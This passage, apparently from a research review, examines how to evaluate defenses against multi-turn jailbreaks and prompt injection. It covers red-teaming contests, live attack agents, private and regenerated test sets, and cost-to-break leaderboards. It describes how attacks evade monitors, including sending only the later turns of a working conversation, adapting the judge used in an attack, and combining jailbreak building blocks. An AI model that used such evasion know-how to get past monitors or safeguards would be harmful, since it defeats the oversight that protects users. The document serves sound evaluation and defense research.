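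Some of the tests used versions of X-Teaming designed to account for the rewriting. Telling the attacker's judge that replies might be reworded, and asking it to be stricter, left the attack success rate (ASR) at 17.0%. Letting the attack continue after its judge gave the top score raised the ASR to 30.8%. In a separate test with a different scoring scale, changing the judge from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 raised the ASR from 6.4% to 34.8%. With the GPT-5.4 judge and no defense, the ASR was 65.2%.

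An informed attacker would make all these changes together, but nobody tried that. The attacks also still relied on a judge's scores to make progress. D-Judge leaves the content of each reply intact, so it should hinder an attacker much less if they look at what a reply contains and ignore how alarming it sounds. Human attackers often work this way, but the study included none.

The 8.6% therefore applies to five attack programs that rely on their usual judge to decide when to stop. After modest changes, the strongest of them succeeded about a third of the time, roughly half its success rate without D-Judge. The defense therefore helps, but an attack redesigned around it could succeed more often. The target model was also old. On GPT-5.4, X-Teaming succeeded only 11.0% of the time without D-Judge and 2.6% with it.

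Gong and colleagues acknowledge that D-Judge is unlikely to work against attacks prepared on another model, because those attacks don't need its feedback. It would therefore probably do little against replayed dialogues. D-Judge rewords the target's responses but doesn't block them, so if a recorded dialogue works on the target, the attacker still gets the content. D-Judge could look weaker on a static benchmark than against many live attackers, whereas defenses usually look stronger on static benchmarks.

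The effect on ordinary users is harder to judge. Average scores on a conversation benchmark fell from 8.99 to 8.34 out of 10, and scores on an instruction-following test barely changed. However, the rewriter is instructed to remove warnings and hedges. In one published example, it turned a description of how people infringe copyright into an instruction to do it. Anyone who asks about a sensitive subject could receive replies like that, and neither benchmark measures the harm.

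### How much history does a monitor need?

An attack spread over a conversation should be easier to detect if the detector reads more of the conversation. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (Sheta, Deuja and colleagues, September 2026) tested this with a detector that pairs the user's text with an agreeable opening word, computes the model's gradient, and compares its direction with the one that known harmful requests produce. The detector reads only the user's messages, before the model replies.

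They scored it by AUC, the chance that a random attack looks more suspicious than a random harmless conversation (0.5 is guessing). The harmless conversations here came from real users:

| Attacks and model | One message at a time | Three messages | Whole history |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human attacks, Llama | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Human attacks, Qwen | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Crescendo attacks, Llama | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.32 |

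On Llama, more history made the detector worse, probably because harmless messages diluted the signal. On Qwen, more history helped, but the detector barely worked. Successful Crescendo attacks looked less suspicious than ordinary chats, because their messages are polite and the harmful content appears in the model's replies.

The choice of harmless conversations mattered even more. With artificial ones, the three-message version had an AUC of 0.98. But the threshold that suited them flagged 91% of the real conversations, which would make the detector unusable. A few of those contained real jailbreak attempts, so not every alarm was false. The attacks were recorded dialogues written without this detector in mind, and Sheta and colleagues explicitly excluded attackers who optimize against it.

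The October 2026 study by Wei and colleagues raises a different difficulty for monitors that rely on long histories. They took successful attacks, removed messages from the beginning, and sent the remaining messages in a new conversation. If v is the original attack's score and vₖ the score when only the last k messages remain, the effective horizon is

H = min { k : vₖ ≥ v − ε }

where ε is a small tolerance. For 111 successful five-message attacks, H averaged 51% of the original length. For attacks of two messages the average was 73%, which means that slightly more than half of them needed only the last message. A lucky rerun can make H too small, so the true figures may be somewhat higher.

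An attacker who has found a working conversation can therefore often start again and send only its later part. A monitor that builds up suspicion over many turns then starts from zero. TRACE, for instance, flagged signs of manipulation in 4% of first turns and 85% of seventh turns under attack. A shortened attack might finish before that happens, although its messages come from the more revealing end of the conversation and TRACE might flag them sooner. Nobody has tested this, because the targets in the horizon experiments had no added monitor. (In Security Arena, targets that remembered earlier attempts resisted better, but a fresh conversation removes that advantage too.)

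Long histories can still be useful because the attacker usually had to search for longer than the final attack lasted to find the messages that worked. A monitor that links a user's conversations could detect that search even if the final attack is short. The study suggests that developers should build monitors that work on short conversations and link separate ones, instead of relying on a long record within a single chat.

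Wei and colleagues also retrained TurnGate so that each decision was rewarded only for its immediate result, and it performed almost as well after they adjusted its threshold. The retrained version still read the whole dialogue, so this result doesn't show that the history is unnecessary.

### How severe were the tests?

TurnGate, TRACE, the adapters and D-Judge were all tested against live attackers that read replies over several turns. This is a harder test than the static attacks behind many of the near-zero attack success rates reported for single-turn defenses. It is still easier than the test by Nasr and colleagues, who adapted their attacks to each of twelve single-turn defenses. Among the multi-turn defenses, only D-Judge was tested in a similar way, and only in part.

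A defense can do well against several general live attacks and still fail completely against one aimed at it. Gong and colleagues' five live attack methods averaged an ASR of 17.0% against Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to break off harmful answers. The reinforcement-learning attack by Nasr and colleagues succeeded against it every time, though the two tests used different setups. Conversational defenses have stopped general attacks better than ordinary filters have, but whether they would withstand a tailored attack is unknown.

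The missing test would give an attacker a full description of the defense and a copy to practice on. The attacker could change any part of its method, including how it scores replies, and could start new conversations while keeping what it had learned. It would practice eliciting one set of forbidden behaviors, then try to elicit a different set within a fixed budget. The evaluator would count a behavior as elicited if any reply that reached the attacker contained the forbidden content, and would give an attacker the same budget against the undefended target. The evaluator would also have to run long, harmless conversations on sensitive subjects through the defense at the same settings, because otherwise a monitor that ended every difficult conversation would get a perfect score.

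## How can an evaluation be renewed as attacks change?

Even a severe test of one defense is weak evidence about the next version. When a developer retrains a model or changes a filter, somebody has to attack it again, and last year's recorded attacks are a poor substitute for new ones. Researchers studying language understanding had a similar problem before chatbots were common. They addressed it by having people write new test items against whichever model was best at the time.

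### New items for each new model

Nie, Williams and colleagues (2020) did this in *Adversarial NLI*. NLI stands for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a passage supports a statement, contradicts it or leaves the question open. Models were scoring close to people on the existing tests, partly because they had learned accidental patterns in how those tests were worded. One round of the new procedure had four steps:

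1. A writer receives a passage and a target answer, such as "contradicts", and writes a statement for which that answer is correct.
2. The current model answers immediately. If it is right, the writer tries again with the same passage.
3. If the model is wrong, other people check that the writer's answer really is correct.
4. The researchers set some of the confirmed items aside as a test, train a stronger model on the rest, and start the next round against that model.

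If Mₜ is the model in round t, x an item and y its correct answer, the test items from that round come from the set

Bₜ = { (x, y) : Mₜ(x) ≠ y, and other people confirm y }

The researchers ran three rounds. About 18% of writers' attempts in the first round produced a confirmed item that fooled the model, compared with about 8% in the second and about 9% in the third. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) then built *Dynabench*, a website where such rounds could continue indefinitely for four tasks, including question answering and hate-speech detection.

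Security tests can use the same cycle, but two things become harder. A judge has to confirm that an attack worked, which is less clear-cut than checking whether a passage contradicts a statement. And Nie and colleagues could simply publish their items, whereas published attacks help real attackers and soon end up in training data. Evaluators have tried at least four ways of renewing security tests:

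| Form | What is new each time | Who attacks | Who holds the attacks | How often | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recurring contest | Attacks, and often scenarios and models | People competing for prizes | The organizer, who may share them | Every month or few months | Prizes and staff |
| Private test set | The models tested, and sometimes the items | Stored attacks, many from contests | The evaluator | At each model release | Collecting and protecting items |
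| Live attacker | The attacks on each target | An attack agent | Whoever runs the test | At every run | Computation |
| Regenerated set | The stored attacks | Attack programs, against other models | Whoever runs the process | Whenever somebody reruns it | Computation |

### One round of the Arena

The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena is the best-documented contest. Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to divert 13 models from their users' tasks, for $40,000 in prizes. Dziemian and colleagues designed scenarios for agents that use software tools, write code or operate a computer screen. Contestants saw the conversation so far but not the model's name, knew which harmful action they had to cause, and wrote the text the agent would read next. They could watch the agent's response and revise as often as they liked before submitting an attempt for judging.

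The attack success rate (ASR), measured over all attempts, including those that contestants never submitted, ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Across all models, 8,648 attacks succeeded, which is 3.2% of attempts but 12.8% of the 67,634 submissions. Contestants eventually broke Opus in 13 of 37 scenarios and Gemini in all 37, so neither the per-attempt nor the per-submission rate measures the chance that a persistent attacker succeeds.

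The scoring rule also lowers the rates. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent's final reply gave the user no sign that anything had happened. Gemini carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of those also met the conditions on the reply. Opus did so in between 1% and 3% of attempts, and about a quarter of those counted. Concealment matters because a user who notices an attack can sometimes undo the damage. But if an agent has already sent away a company's customer records, telling the user does little to reduce the harm.

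The number of successful attacks on each model rose roughly linearly with the number of attempts, and Dziemian reports no sign of a plateau. If contestants had been using up a small stock of weaknesses, successes would have become rarer toward the end, so the contest probably stopped well before they had found all the ways to make the models fail.

A straight line is weaker evidence that people kept finding new *kinds* of attack, because a few skilled people could produce one by reusing a few ideas across many scenarios. Dziemian and colleagues removed only exact duplicates for the same model and scenario, so a contestant could change a few words and score another success. One person submitted every version of a template that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Several models' curves also became steeper partway through, possibly because somebody had found a good method and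 started reusing it.

### Did the updates happen?

Gray Swan, the company that ran the contest, planned to repeat it every quarter with new scenarios and the latest models. It has apparently done so more often. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (Reflection Team, 2026) lists rounds in the last quarter of 2025, the first quarter of 2026, and April, June, July and August 2026. The team works for Reflection AI, a model developer that has since co-sponsored a contest, so it should know the schedule, but it also has a stake in the contests.

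On October 20, 2026, Gray Swan relaunched the platform and opened its largest prompt-injection contest so far. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI put up $300,000 in prizes, and that new scenarios came out each week until November 2. Contestants now attack agents in simulated environments, for instance by planting text on a web page or forum that an agent will visit. The new site also has beginners' challenges that stay open between contests, training certificates, and a route into paid testing work for the best attackers.

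The beginners' challenges address a shortage of attackers. In the first contest, in September 2024, people broke some models within minutes and nearly all within about a day, and the top contestant was a lawyer from Melbourne. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that attacking agents takes more technical skill, and that fewer people are now both able and willing to do it. If ASR falls from one contest to the next, it could be because the models improved or because the best attackers stopped taking part.

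The November contest, at least, seems to have drawn plenty of interest. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of the company's safety tests, reports 4,508 participants, 5.7 million messages and 157,308 successful attacks in 12 days. The ASR per message ranged from 0.3% to 11.4% across models. But only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, made a successful attack. Participants sent an average of nearly 1,300 messages each, which suggests that many automated part of their work or sent the same message to several models.

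### What contests cost and what they miss

The first Arena paid out less than $5 in prizes per successful attack. That figure excludes the cost of designing scenarios, running the models and checking the results, which was probably larger. The prize money per success also varied widely between models, and $40,000 bought only about 60 successes against Opus.

Prizes influence what people look for. In the contest that Nasr and colleagues ran on prompt-injection defenses, a $200 prize for each challenge went to whoever had the shortest working text, and anyone could take it by finding a shorter one. This rule and the scoring, which also favored short texts, discouraged long attacks. In the Arena, contestants could choose which models and scenarios to attack, so many may have focused on easy targets. However, Dziemian and colleagues found that a similar number of people attacked each model, mostly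 130 to 160, and that this number had no clear relation to ASR.

A contest also can't test what its rules exclude. The first Arena allowed one injected text per attempt, and attackers couldn't continue the conversation after the agent responded. Its organizers asked companies to switch off their filters, and most of the models ran without extended reasoning. The contest therefore couldn't test gradual attacks or how well a complete product would resist. In other respects it was easier for attackers than real life, because they could read the conversation they were attacking, which an outsider who sends a malicious email usually can't do.

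A contest may also fail to attract some attackers, because someone with an attack that works on a widely used product may be able to earn far more from it elsewhere.

CAISI still considers contests particularly useful for models that already resist known static attacks. That seems right, because several hundred people with a financial incentive can often find weaknesses that recorded attacks miss.

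### Who gets the attacks

After a contest, the organizer has thousands of working attacks that several groups want. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (2024) describes an academic contest in which teams first built defenses to protect a secret and then tried to extract other teams' secrets. The organizers published everything, including more than 137,000 multi-turn conversations. Anyone can check or reuse the conversations, including developers who want to train on them.

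Gray Swan divided up the data from the Arena instead:

| Recipient | What it receives |
| --- | --- |
| AI companies that took part | Attacks on their own models and on open-weight models |
| CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute | The full competition data |
| The public | The scenarios and judging system, plus 95 attacks on one open-weight model |
| Other researchers | A test on the full benchmark, on request |

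Developers who receive attacks will train on them, which is part of the purpose of sharing them. Gray Swan can still test a developer's next model with the attacks that developer never received, namely those on other companies' closed models.

This reserve should be useful for most developers, but it may be nearly useless for the most robust one, Anthropic. Anthropic received the attacks that had broken its own models, and attacks that had broken GPT-5, GPT-5.1 or Grok 4 worked on Opus only 1% to 5% of the time. Anthropic's next model could therefore do very well on the reserve without being any more robust than Opus, and Gray Swan would need new attacks to test whether it was.

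### Keeping the test items private

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which Gray Swan launched in December 2026, relies more heavily on secrecy. Gray Swan writes the test items, keeps them private so they stay out of training data, runs new models on them and publishes the scores. The company's contests supply attacks. By early December the tracker had 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models.

Two of the benchmarks measure how well models resist single-turn and multi-turn jailbreaks about chemical and biological weapons. On the chemical weapons benchmark, the chance that a single attempt would succeed was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 2.3% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. These rates are low but still separate the models. However, they are for an attacker who tries only once, and 15 independent attempts could raise the rate for Astra to as much as 19%.

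Keeping test items private prevents the simplest kind of leakage, in which a developer trains on a published file. The developer can still train on similar attacks, including those it received after a contest. A model can also improve against a whole family of attacks without its developer seeing the test items. And because stored attacks are static, a private set can't reveal, between updates, a weakness that nobody had found when the evaluator assembled it.

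Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to catch. Chouldechova and colleagues had to read the "forbidden" requests in an earlier study to show that some were harmless. With private items, outsiders have to trust that the requests are really forbidden, that the items differ from each other and that the judge is accurate. Gray Swan publishes the data behind its charts, keeps a log of changes and invites people to report errors, but none of this lets an outsider regrade a reply. The Arena's arrangement is better in this respect because two government institutes have the full data and can run the whole benchmark without the company.

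Independent checks are especially important because Gray Swan has a commercial interest in the results. In *Research-First AI Security*, the company offers both testing and protection for AI systems and says the Arena informs everything it does. Dziemian's article about the first Arena ends by inviting readers to book a demonstration of these products. High attack rates help to sell protection. But AI companies sponsor the contests and pay for tests, and they would rather see low rates for their own models, so there is no reason to expect the two pressures to cancel out.

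On December 2 the tracker added prompt-injection results for a version of the open-weight model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL that carries Gray Swan's own product, the Cygnet defense. An earlier version of Cygnet looked perfect in its developers' own tests but then failed against most of the human attacks in Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks. A seller's score for its own defense on a private test is weak evidence until somebody else can repeat it, though the new results may be accurate.

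Sponsors can also influence a contest. Anthropic proposed and helped design the first Arena, and its models ranked as the most robust. The contestants didn't know which models they were attacking, and the British and American institutes commented on the scoring, so deliberate favoritism seems unlikely. A subtler bias is possible, because a company that helps choose scenarios may choose ones that resemble attacks it has already trained against.

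*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticizes one attempt to regulate such conflicts, the AI Evaluator Forum's independence rules. Among other gaps, the rules do not cover an evaluator's recent employment or pending job offers, and they can't stop the hope of future access from influencing a current evaluation. The problem of access applies to anyone who tests closed models before release, because the developer decides whom to invite next time.

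### Shipping a live attacker

Evaluators can distribute a way to generate attacks instead of a stored set of them, as Jain and colleagues do with Security Arena, their 21-scenario benchmark. Every run produces new attacks, and an evaluator can replace the attacking model whenever a better one appears. Anyone can run the benchmark, so outsiders can verify a published result without asking the original team for secret data.

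A live attacker is especially useful when a developer changes a defense. Jain and colleagues added a paragraph to the target's instructions, telling it to trust the main task over later additions that contradicted it. They ran 540 attacks across six scenarios, half with the paragraph and half without. ASR fell from 40.7% to 25.9%. Successes fell from 13 of 45 to none in the scenario about accepting a conference paper, but stayed at 18 of 45 in the one about a previous user's password. Replaying old attacks would not have shown whether the paragraph worked or the attacks no longer fitted. The live attacker made a new attempt each time, although it was not necessarily trying to defeat the paragraph.

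Evaluators can also renew the attacker by improving the program around the attacking model. In March and April 2026, Jain and colleagues held a competition in which 21 attack programs and 20 defense programs all used the same small model, GPT-OSS-20B. The entrants practiced on ten scenarios, and the organizers scored them on the other 21. Attackers won 3,439 of 17,584 scored runs, or about 20%. The best and worst attack programs differed by 23 percentage points, and the best and worst defense programs by more than 26. An evaluator who always uses the newest model but never improves the program around it could therefore miss many weaknesses.

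The Reflection Team compared fixed and live tests of harmful requests to agents, and found that the fixed test had almost saturated. In the fixed version, the target received a prepared record of an agent's work up to the point of a harmful action. In the live version, an automated attacker posed as a user, started with a legitimate task and adapted its requests over as many as 15 turns. These are the rates at which five of the 13 models complied:

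| Model | Fixed record | Live attacker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.0% | 7.0% |
| Beam | 0.0% | 14.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.0% | 23.3% |
| Inkling 1T | 0.0% | 37.0% |

The fixed test could not distinguish eight of the 13 models, which all scored 0.0%, but the live test did. The gap between the two tests' scores doesn't measure the effect of adaptation, because the scenarios and scoring differed. The live test counted a single useful step toward the harmful goal as a failure, even if the model refused later. The live attacker also had many turns to obtain that step, while the fixed test scored only the next response.

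The main expense of running a live attacker is computation. The main experiment in Security Arena involved 945 runs of up to 15 rounds, which could have required more than 14,000 messages from the attacker and as many replies. Jain and colleagues could only estimate their resource use afterward, because they hadn't recorded it for each call. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) instead reports cost as its result, estimating how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak a model into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. In July 2026, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for less than $300, while the other two models tested, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, withstood the attacks.

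A live attacker can find only the attacks that its model can produce and does not refuse to write. Jain and colleagues note that people can pursue strategies that a safety-trained attacking model refuses to use. The targets in their tests also had no working tools, which rules out attacks that depend on what an agent does over several actions. The scenarios and success checks stay the same, so this kind of benchmark keeps testing the same goals even as the attacks change. A developer could also train on the public scenarios, although memorizing old attacks would help less than it does with a static benchmark.

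*GreyZone* (2026) leaves the choice of attacker open. Each scenario fixes the application, its security policy, what the attacker may do, and how a program checks for a violation. Different testing services can then attack the same scenario with their own methods, so evaluators can compare attackers as well as targets. A service can also join with a method that did not exist when the scenario was written.

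Contests can also improve automated attackers. Gray Swan trains its attack agent, Shade, partly on techniques from the Arena. Shade can then use a technique that one contestant found to test many later models, adapting it to each one. When Reflection AI hired Gray Swan to test Beam, Shade could make up to 200 attempts on each scenario, spread over several conversations. But Shade is private, so outsiders can't run it.

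### Regenerating the attacks automatically

The cheapest form of renewal is to rebuild a static set from time to time. *Jailbreak Distillation* (2025) describes a process for doing so. Existing attack programs first produce a large pool of candidate prompts by attacking a few development models. A selection step then keeps the most effective ones. In the simplest version, each candidate a gets a score equal to its average success on the m development models D₁ to Dₘ:

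score(a) = (1/m) · Σⱼ s(a, Dⱼ)

As before, s is 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails. The evaluator keeps the candidates with the highest scores and sends them to every new target. In tests on 13 models not used in the selection, attacks chosen this way succeeded more often than those in older safety benchmarks.

This process favors attacks that work on several models, which should help them transfer. All targets still receive the same prompts, so a test is easy to repeat. When the set saturates, the evaluator can run the process again with newer attack programs and development models, with hardly any human work. Song and colleagues did something similar on a small scale when they made new dialogues for their test of GPT-5.

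Regeneration partly solves the problem of secrecy. An evaluator can publish the process for generating test items but keep each new set private until the test is over. Outsiders can then inspect the items, or generate their own set and see whether they get a similar score. But a developer can also run the published process and train on what it produces. The model would then be tested on new items made by methods it had already been trained on, as happened when OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra with the attacker it had used in training.

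Each new set is also static once it is finished. It contains no attacks designed for the target's particular defenses, and the models used to develop it are often weaker than the systems it will test. Because the candidates come from existing attack programs, the process can produce new wordings and combinations, but it is unlikely to produce a kind of attack that none of those programs can generate until a person or a more inventive attack agent has found it.

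## How can results be compared when the attacker keeps changing?

A static benchmark tests every target with the same attacks, but those attacks become less effective as models change. Evaluators can keep the test hard by updating the attacks, but then the new results aren't directly comparable with the old ones. If the attack success rate (ASR) falls after an update, the defenses may have improved, or the new attackers may be weaker.

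### Two extra tests

Suppose an evaluator attacks a chatbot in 2025 and gets an ASR of 40%. In 2026 the evaluator uses a new attacker on the chatbot's next version and gets 20%. Running the old attacker on the new target, and the new attacker on the old target, can show what changed. Here are invented results for three explanations:

| Attacker | Target | The defense improved | The new attacker is weaker | The developer trained against the old attacker |
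| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | 2025 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 2026 | 2026 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2025 | 2026 | 18% | 41% | 3% |
| 2026 | 2025 | 42% | 21% | 22% |

The last two rows are needed to tell the explanations apart. If the defense improved, both attackers do worse on the 2026 target. If the new attacker is weaker, it does badly on both targets, while the old attacker does as well as before.

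Let ASR(a, D) be the success rate of attacker a on target D, with 1 for 2025 and 2 for 2026. The change then splits into two parts:

ASR(a₂, D₂) − ASR(a₁, D₁) = [ASR(a₁, D₂) − ASR(a₁, D₁)] + [ASR(a₂, D₂) − ASR(a₁, D₂)]

The first bracket measures how changing the target affects the old attacker's results, and the second measures how switching attackers affects the results on the new target. An improved defense gives −22 and +2 percentage points, and a weaker attacker gives +1 and −21. In the last column the parts are −37 and +17, but the defense improved only against the old attacker, because the new one does about equally well on both targets. The −37 alone would suggest a broader improvement, so the evaluator also needs the test that the formula leaves out, which runs the new attacker on the old target.

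The last column also shows how a fixed attack program can become less effective over time. It writes new messages for each target, but its methods stay the same, and developers learn to defend against them. Crescendo, for instance, has done much worse on GPT-5 than on GPT-4o.

Running all four tests is often hard because companies retire closed models. Jain and colleagues warn that providers can also change a model's default settings. Open-weight models avoid this problem, because an evaluator can store a copy and run it years later as either attacker or target. Organizers can't exactly repeat a contest with human attackers, but they can include last year's models in this year's contest. The evaluator also has to keep the same judge or rescore the old replies with the new one.

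### What fixed datasets do well

Fixed datasets are easy enough to run on nearly every model, which matters because developers otherwise choose their own tests. In *HELM Safety*, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) cited a count of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, of which developers had used only 12 to evaluate leading models. In response, they ran the same five benchmarks on 24 models.

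Outsiders can also inspect the results. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page shows the replies of 81 models to 450 prompts, some harmful and some that only sound harmful. Anyone who doubts a score can read the replies it is based on, which is rarely possible after a live attack on a commercial product.

The lab also fits a simple statistical model to these replies:

p = σ(θ − z)

Here p is the chance that a model handles a prompt correctly, θ is the model's general ability on the test, z is the prompt's difficulty, and σ is a curve that turns the difference between ability and difficulty into a probability. The formula was fitted to 80% of the replies and predicted the rest fairly well, with an AUC of 0.90. With a formula like this, an evaluator could replace some of the prompts each year, use the remaining ones to put old and new prompts on the same scale, and compare models that never took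 exactly the same test. However, the shared prompts would be the oldest and the most likely to have leaked into training data.

With a fixed list of requests, evaluators can also write a separate scoring guide for each request and check the automated judge carefully. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI Security Leaderboard*, for a leaderboard from the research nonprofit FAR.AI. People graded 600 replies and agreed with the judge on 89%. The judge wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes. These figures come after a second round of grading. Because that round covered only the disagreements, it could make the judge look better but not worse.

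Fixed attacks are especially useful for detecting when old failures return. Timm and colleagues ran the same 1,500 attacks on Grok 4.3 and its successor, Grok 4.5. The number of attacks that worked reliably fell from ten to zero in biology, but stayed about the same or rose in the other four subjects. Because the attacks were identical, differences in the attacker's strength can't explain these changes. A live attacker might have missed them, since it might never have tried some of the attacks that worked on the newer model.

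Some fixed prompt sets can also still separate models. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports results on 1,849 prompts from Scale AI, a data and testing company. The leading open-weight model gave a forbidden answer 44% of the time, while every closed frontier model stayed below 16%. The two best were below 1%, so the set is nearly saturated for them. The AIMS Lab already lists XSTest as saturated.

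### A current index and what its score covers

On December 1, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a Safety Index that combines five evaluations. Four are public, and the fifth is the company's own test of whether refusals hold up under common adversarial techniques. The score averages how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it answers similar harmless ones, with more weight on refusals. A model that refused everything would therefore not get a perfect score.

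The index covers offensive hacking, self-harm, child safety, and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. It focuses on harms that nearly everybody condemns. It leaves privacy, manipulation, bias and malicious tool calls for later versions. Artificial Analysis also plans to add more sophisticated adversarial techniques.

A buyer can use the index to rule out models that comply with plainly harmful requests or refuse too many ordinary ones. But two models with the same score may have very different refusal rates, and neither rate estimates what an attacker who studied the product could achieve. The company tests closed models through their developers' own services and open-weight models without safety filters. This is realistic because an attacker can run an open-weight model without filters, but it means the index compares open-weight models alone with closed models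 that may have filters.

### Reporting more than one number

Much of the confusion in comparing results from different years comes from reporting each test as a single attack success rate (ASR). Ulurmak and Kurban recommend reporting success after numbers of attempts set in advance. An evaluator might give the ASR after 1, 10 and 100 attempts, because the target that does best against one attempt may not do best against 100. Setting these numbers in advance also prevents the evaluator from choosing the one that gives the most convenient result.

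Confidence intervals are still uncommon. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 benchmark articles, which found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. In Security Arena, the benchmark by Jain and colleagues, attackers broke Opus 4.6 in 25 of 315 runs and GPT-5.4 in 30 of 315. If the two models were equally robust, a difference at least that large would still appear more than half the time. The runs also cover only 21 scenarios, and no attacker ever succeeded in six of them, so the average depends heavily on which scenarios the designers included.

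Results for each scenario can matter more than the average. In July 2026, Jain and colleagues repeated three of their scenarios with more runs, using Opus as the attacker. In two of them, Opus and Gemini had opposite weaknesses as targets:

| Target | Revealed a previous user's password | Accepted a paper it should have rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.6 | 38 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| GPT-5.4 | 14 of 60 | 1 of 60 |
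| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12 of 60 | 47 of 60 |

The average attack success rate across these two scenarios is 32% for Opus and 49% for Gemini. A company whose assistant holds passwords should still prefer Gemini's results. The formula for XSTest assumes that a single ability explains a model's performance on every item, and these two models clearly don't fit that assumption.

The type of attack can also change the ranking. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a study of closed models done for Cisco, which sells AI security products, found that single-turn and multi-turn attacks ranked the models differently. If an evaluator switches from one type to the other between years, the ranking could change even if the models stay the same.

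### Pooling attackers

An evaluator can also depend less on any one attacker by using several. Security Arena had three, and each made 105 runs against every target. These are the numbers of distinct successful inputs:

| Target | Best single attacker (105 runs) | All three attackers (315 runs) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.6 | 15 | 25 |
| GPT-5.4 | 16 | 30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24 | 53 |

The pool found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best attacker, but it made three times as many runs. The pool's totals equal its number of successful runs, so no two successes used the same input. If the best attacker had made all 315 runs and kept finding new inputs at the same rate, it would have found about 45, 48 and 72, more than the pool did in each case.

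These counts are therefore a weak argument for pooling. A better argument is that attackers miss different weaknesses. In the game scenario, for example, GPT-5.4 succeeded where Opus, the stronger attacker overall, at first failed. Evaluators should probably report both how many scenarios the pool broke and how many the best attacker broke alone with the same total budget.

Pooling also helps with comparisons over time, because a pool that keeps last year's attackers and adds new ones doesn't get weaker. The new attackers make the pool more expensive to run. They also make it stronger, so old targets need new scores too, like the updated accuracies on RobustBench.

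### Measuring the cost of a break

An evaluator can fix what counts as success and measure the budget needed to achieve it, as FAR.AI's leaderboard does, instead of measuring success at a fixed budget. Timm and colleagues collected 67 building blocks of jailbreaks, mostly adapted from public sources, which can form more than 100 million combinations. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer (someone who attacks systems to test them) assembled another 500.

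They tested each combination on requests about cyber, explosives, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) topics. If a combination worked on at least 4 of 8 requests in a domain, they tried it on 24 others. If it worked on at least half of those, they tried it on the full set of 72. They counted it as a reliable break, or "universal jailbreak", if it worked on at least 75% of the full set.

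| Model | Reliable breaks among 1,000 random combinations | Reliable breaks among 500 expert combinations | Average spending per random break |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

The two amounts under $300 are total spending divided by the number of breaks found. A real attacker needs only one break, so Timm and colleagues also modeled somebody who tries combinations in random order and stops at the first reliable one. The expected cost is

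cost = c · n · (1/w) · r

where c is the price of one attempt, n is the average number of attempts per combination, and w is the average chance that a combination passes both a quick screen and a longer confirmation test. The correction r is at least 1, and it grows when the successful combinations are near-duplicates of each other. This gives $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini, depending on the domain. Biology is the exception, because neither model had a reliable break there.

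An attacker who skips the quick screen would pay much more, between $1,900 and $6,200 for Gemini. The amounts also apply only to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools. The models ranked in the same order under all the settings the researchers tried, so the ranking is more reliable than any particular dollar amount.

Dollar figures can also be misleading when compared across years. The cost is proportional to c, so if a provider halves its prices, its model becomes half as expensive to break even though the defense hasn't changed. Publishing the number of attempts alongside the cost would solve this.

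### What it means that two models held

Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had no reliable breaks. The leaderboard gives their cost as more than $14,200, based on a standard rule for experiments with no successes. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of all combinations do, so an attacker would have to try more than 330 on average. But some attackers would need far fewer tries than the average. If 0.3% of combinations worked, about a quarter of attackers would find one within their first 100. The $14,200 figure is the same for both models, so it doesn't show which one is more robust.

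The judge may have missed some breaks. By the earlier formula for expected ASR, a judge with the error rates above would record a 75% success rate only if an attack really worked on about 98% of requests. The true figure is probably lower, because the way the graded replies were chosen likely overstates how often the judge misses successes by strong attacks. The judge missed a third of real successes in biology, which could partly explain the lack of breaks on Grok 4.5 and Gemini there. Human graders found no real successes in the replies from earlier Claude and GPT models, so the judge's miss rate on those models is unknown.

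Most importantly, all 1,500 attacks were static. Some had a scripted follow-up message, but none changed in response to the target. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive methods because of their cost, and note that these can be particularly effective against the most robust targets. In the earlier red-team study of Fable 5, live attacks likewise succeeded where fixed ones had mostly failed. FAR.AI says in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that the result is "not a certificate of safety." The result is still good evidence that an attacker who combines well-known tricks at random would find these two models much harder to break than the other two.

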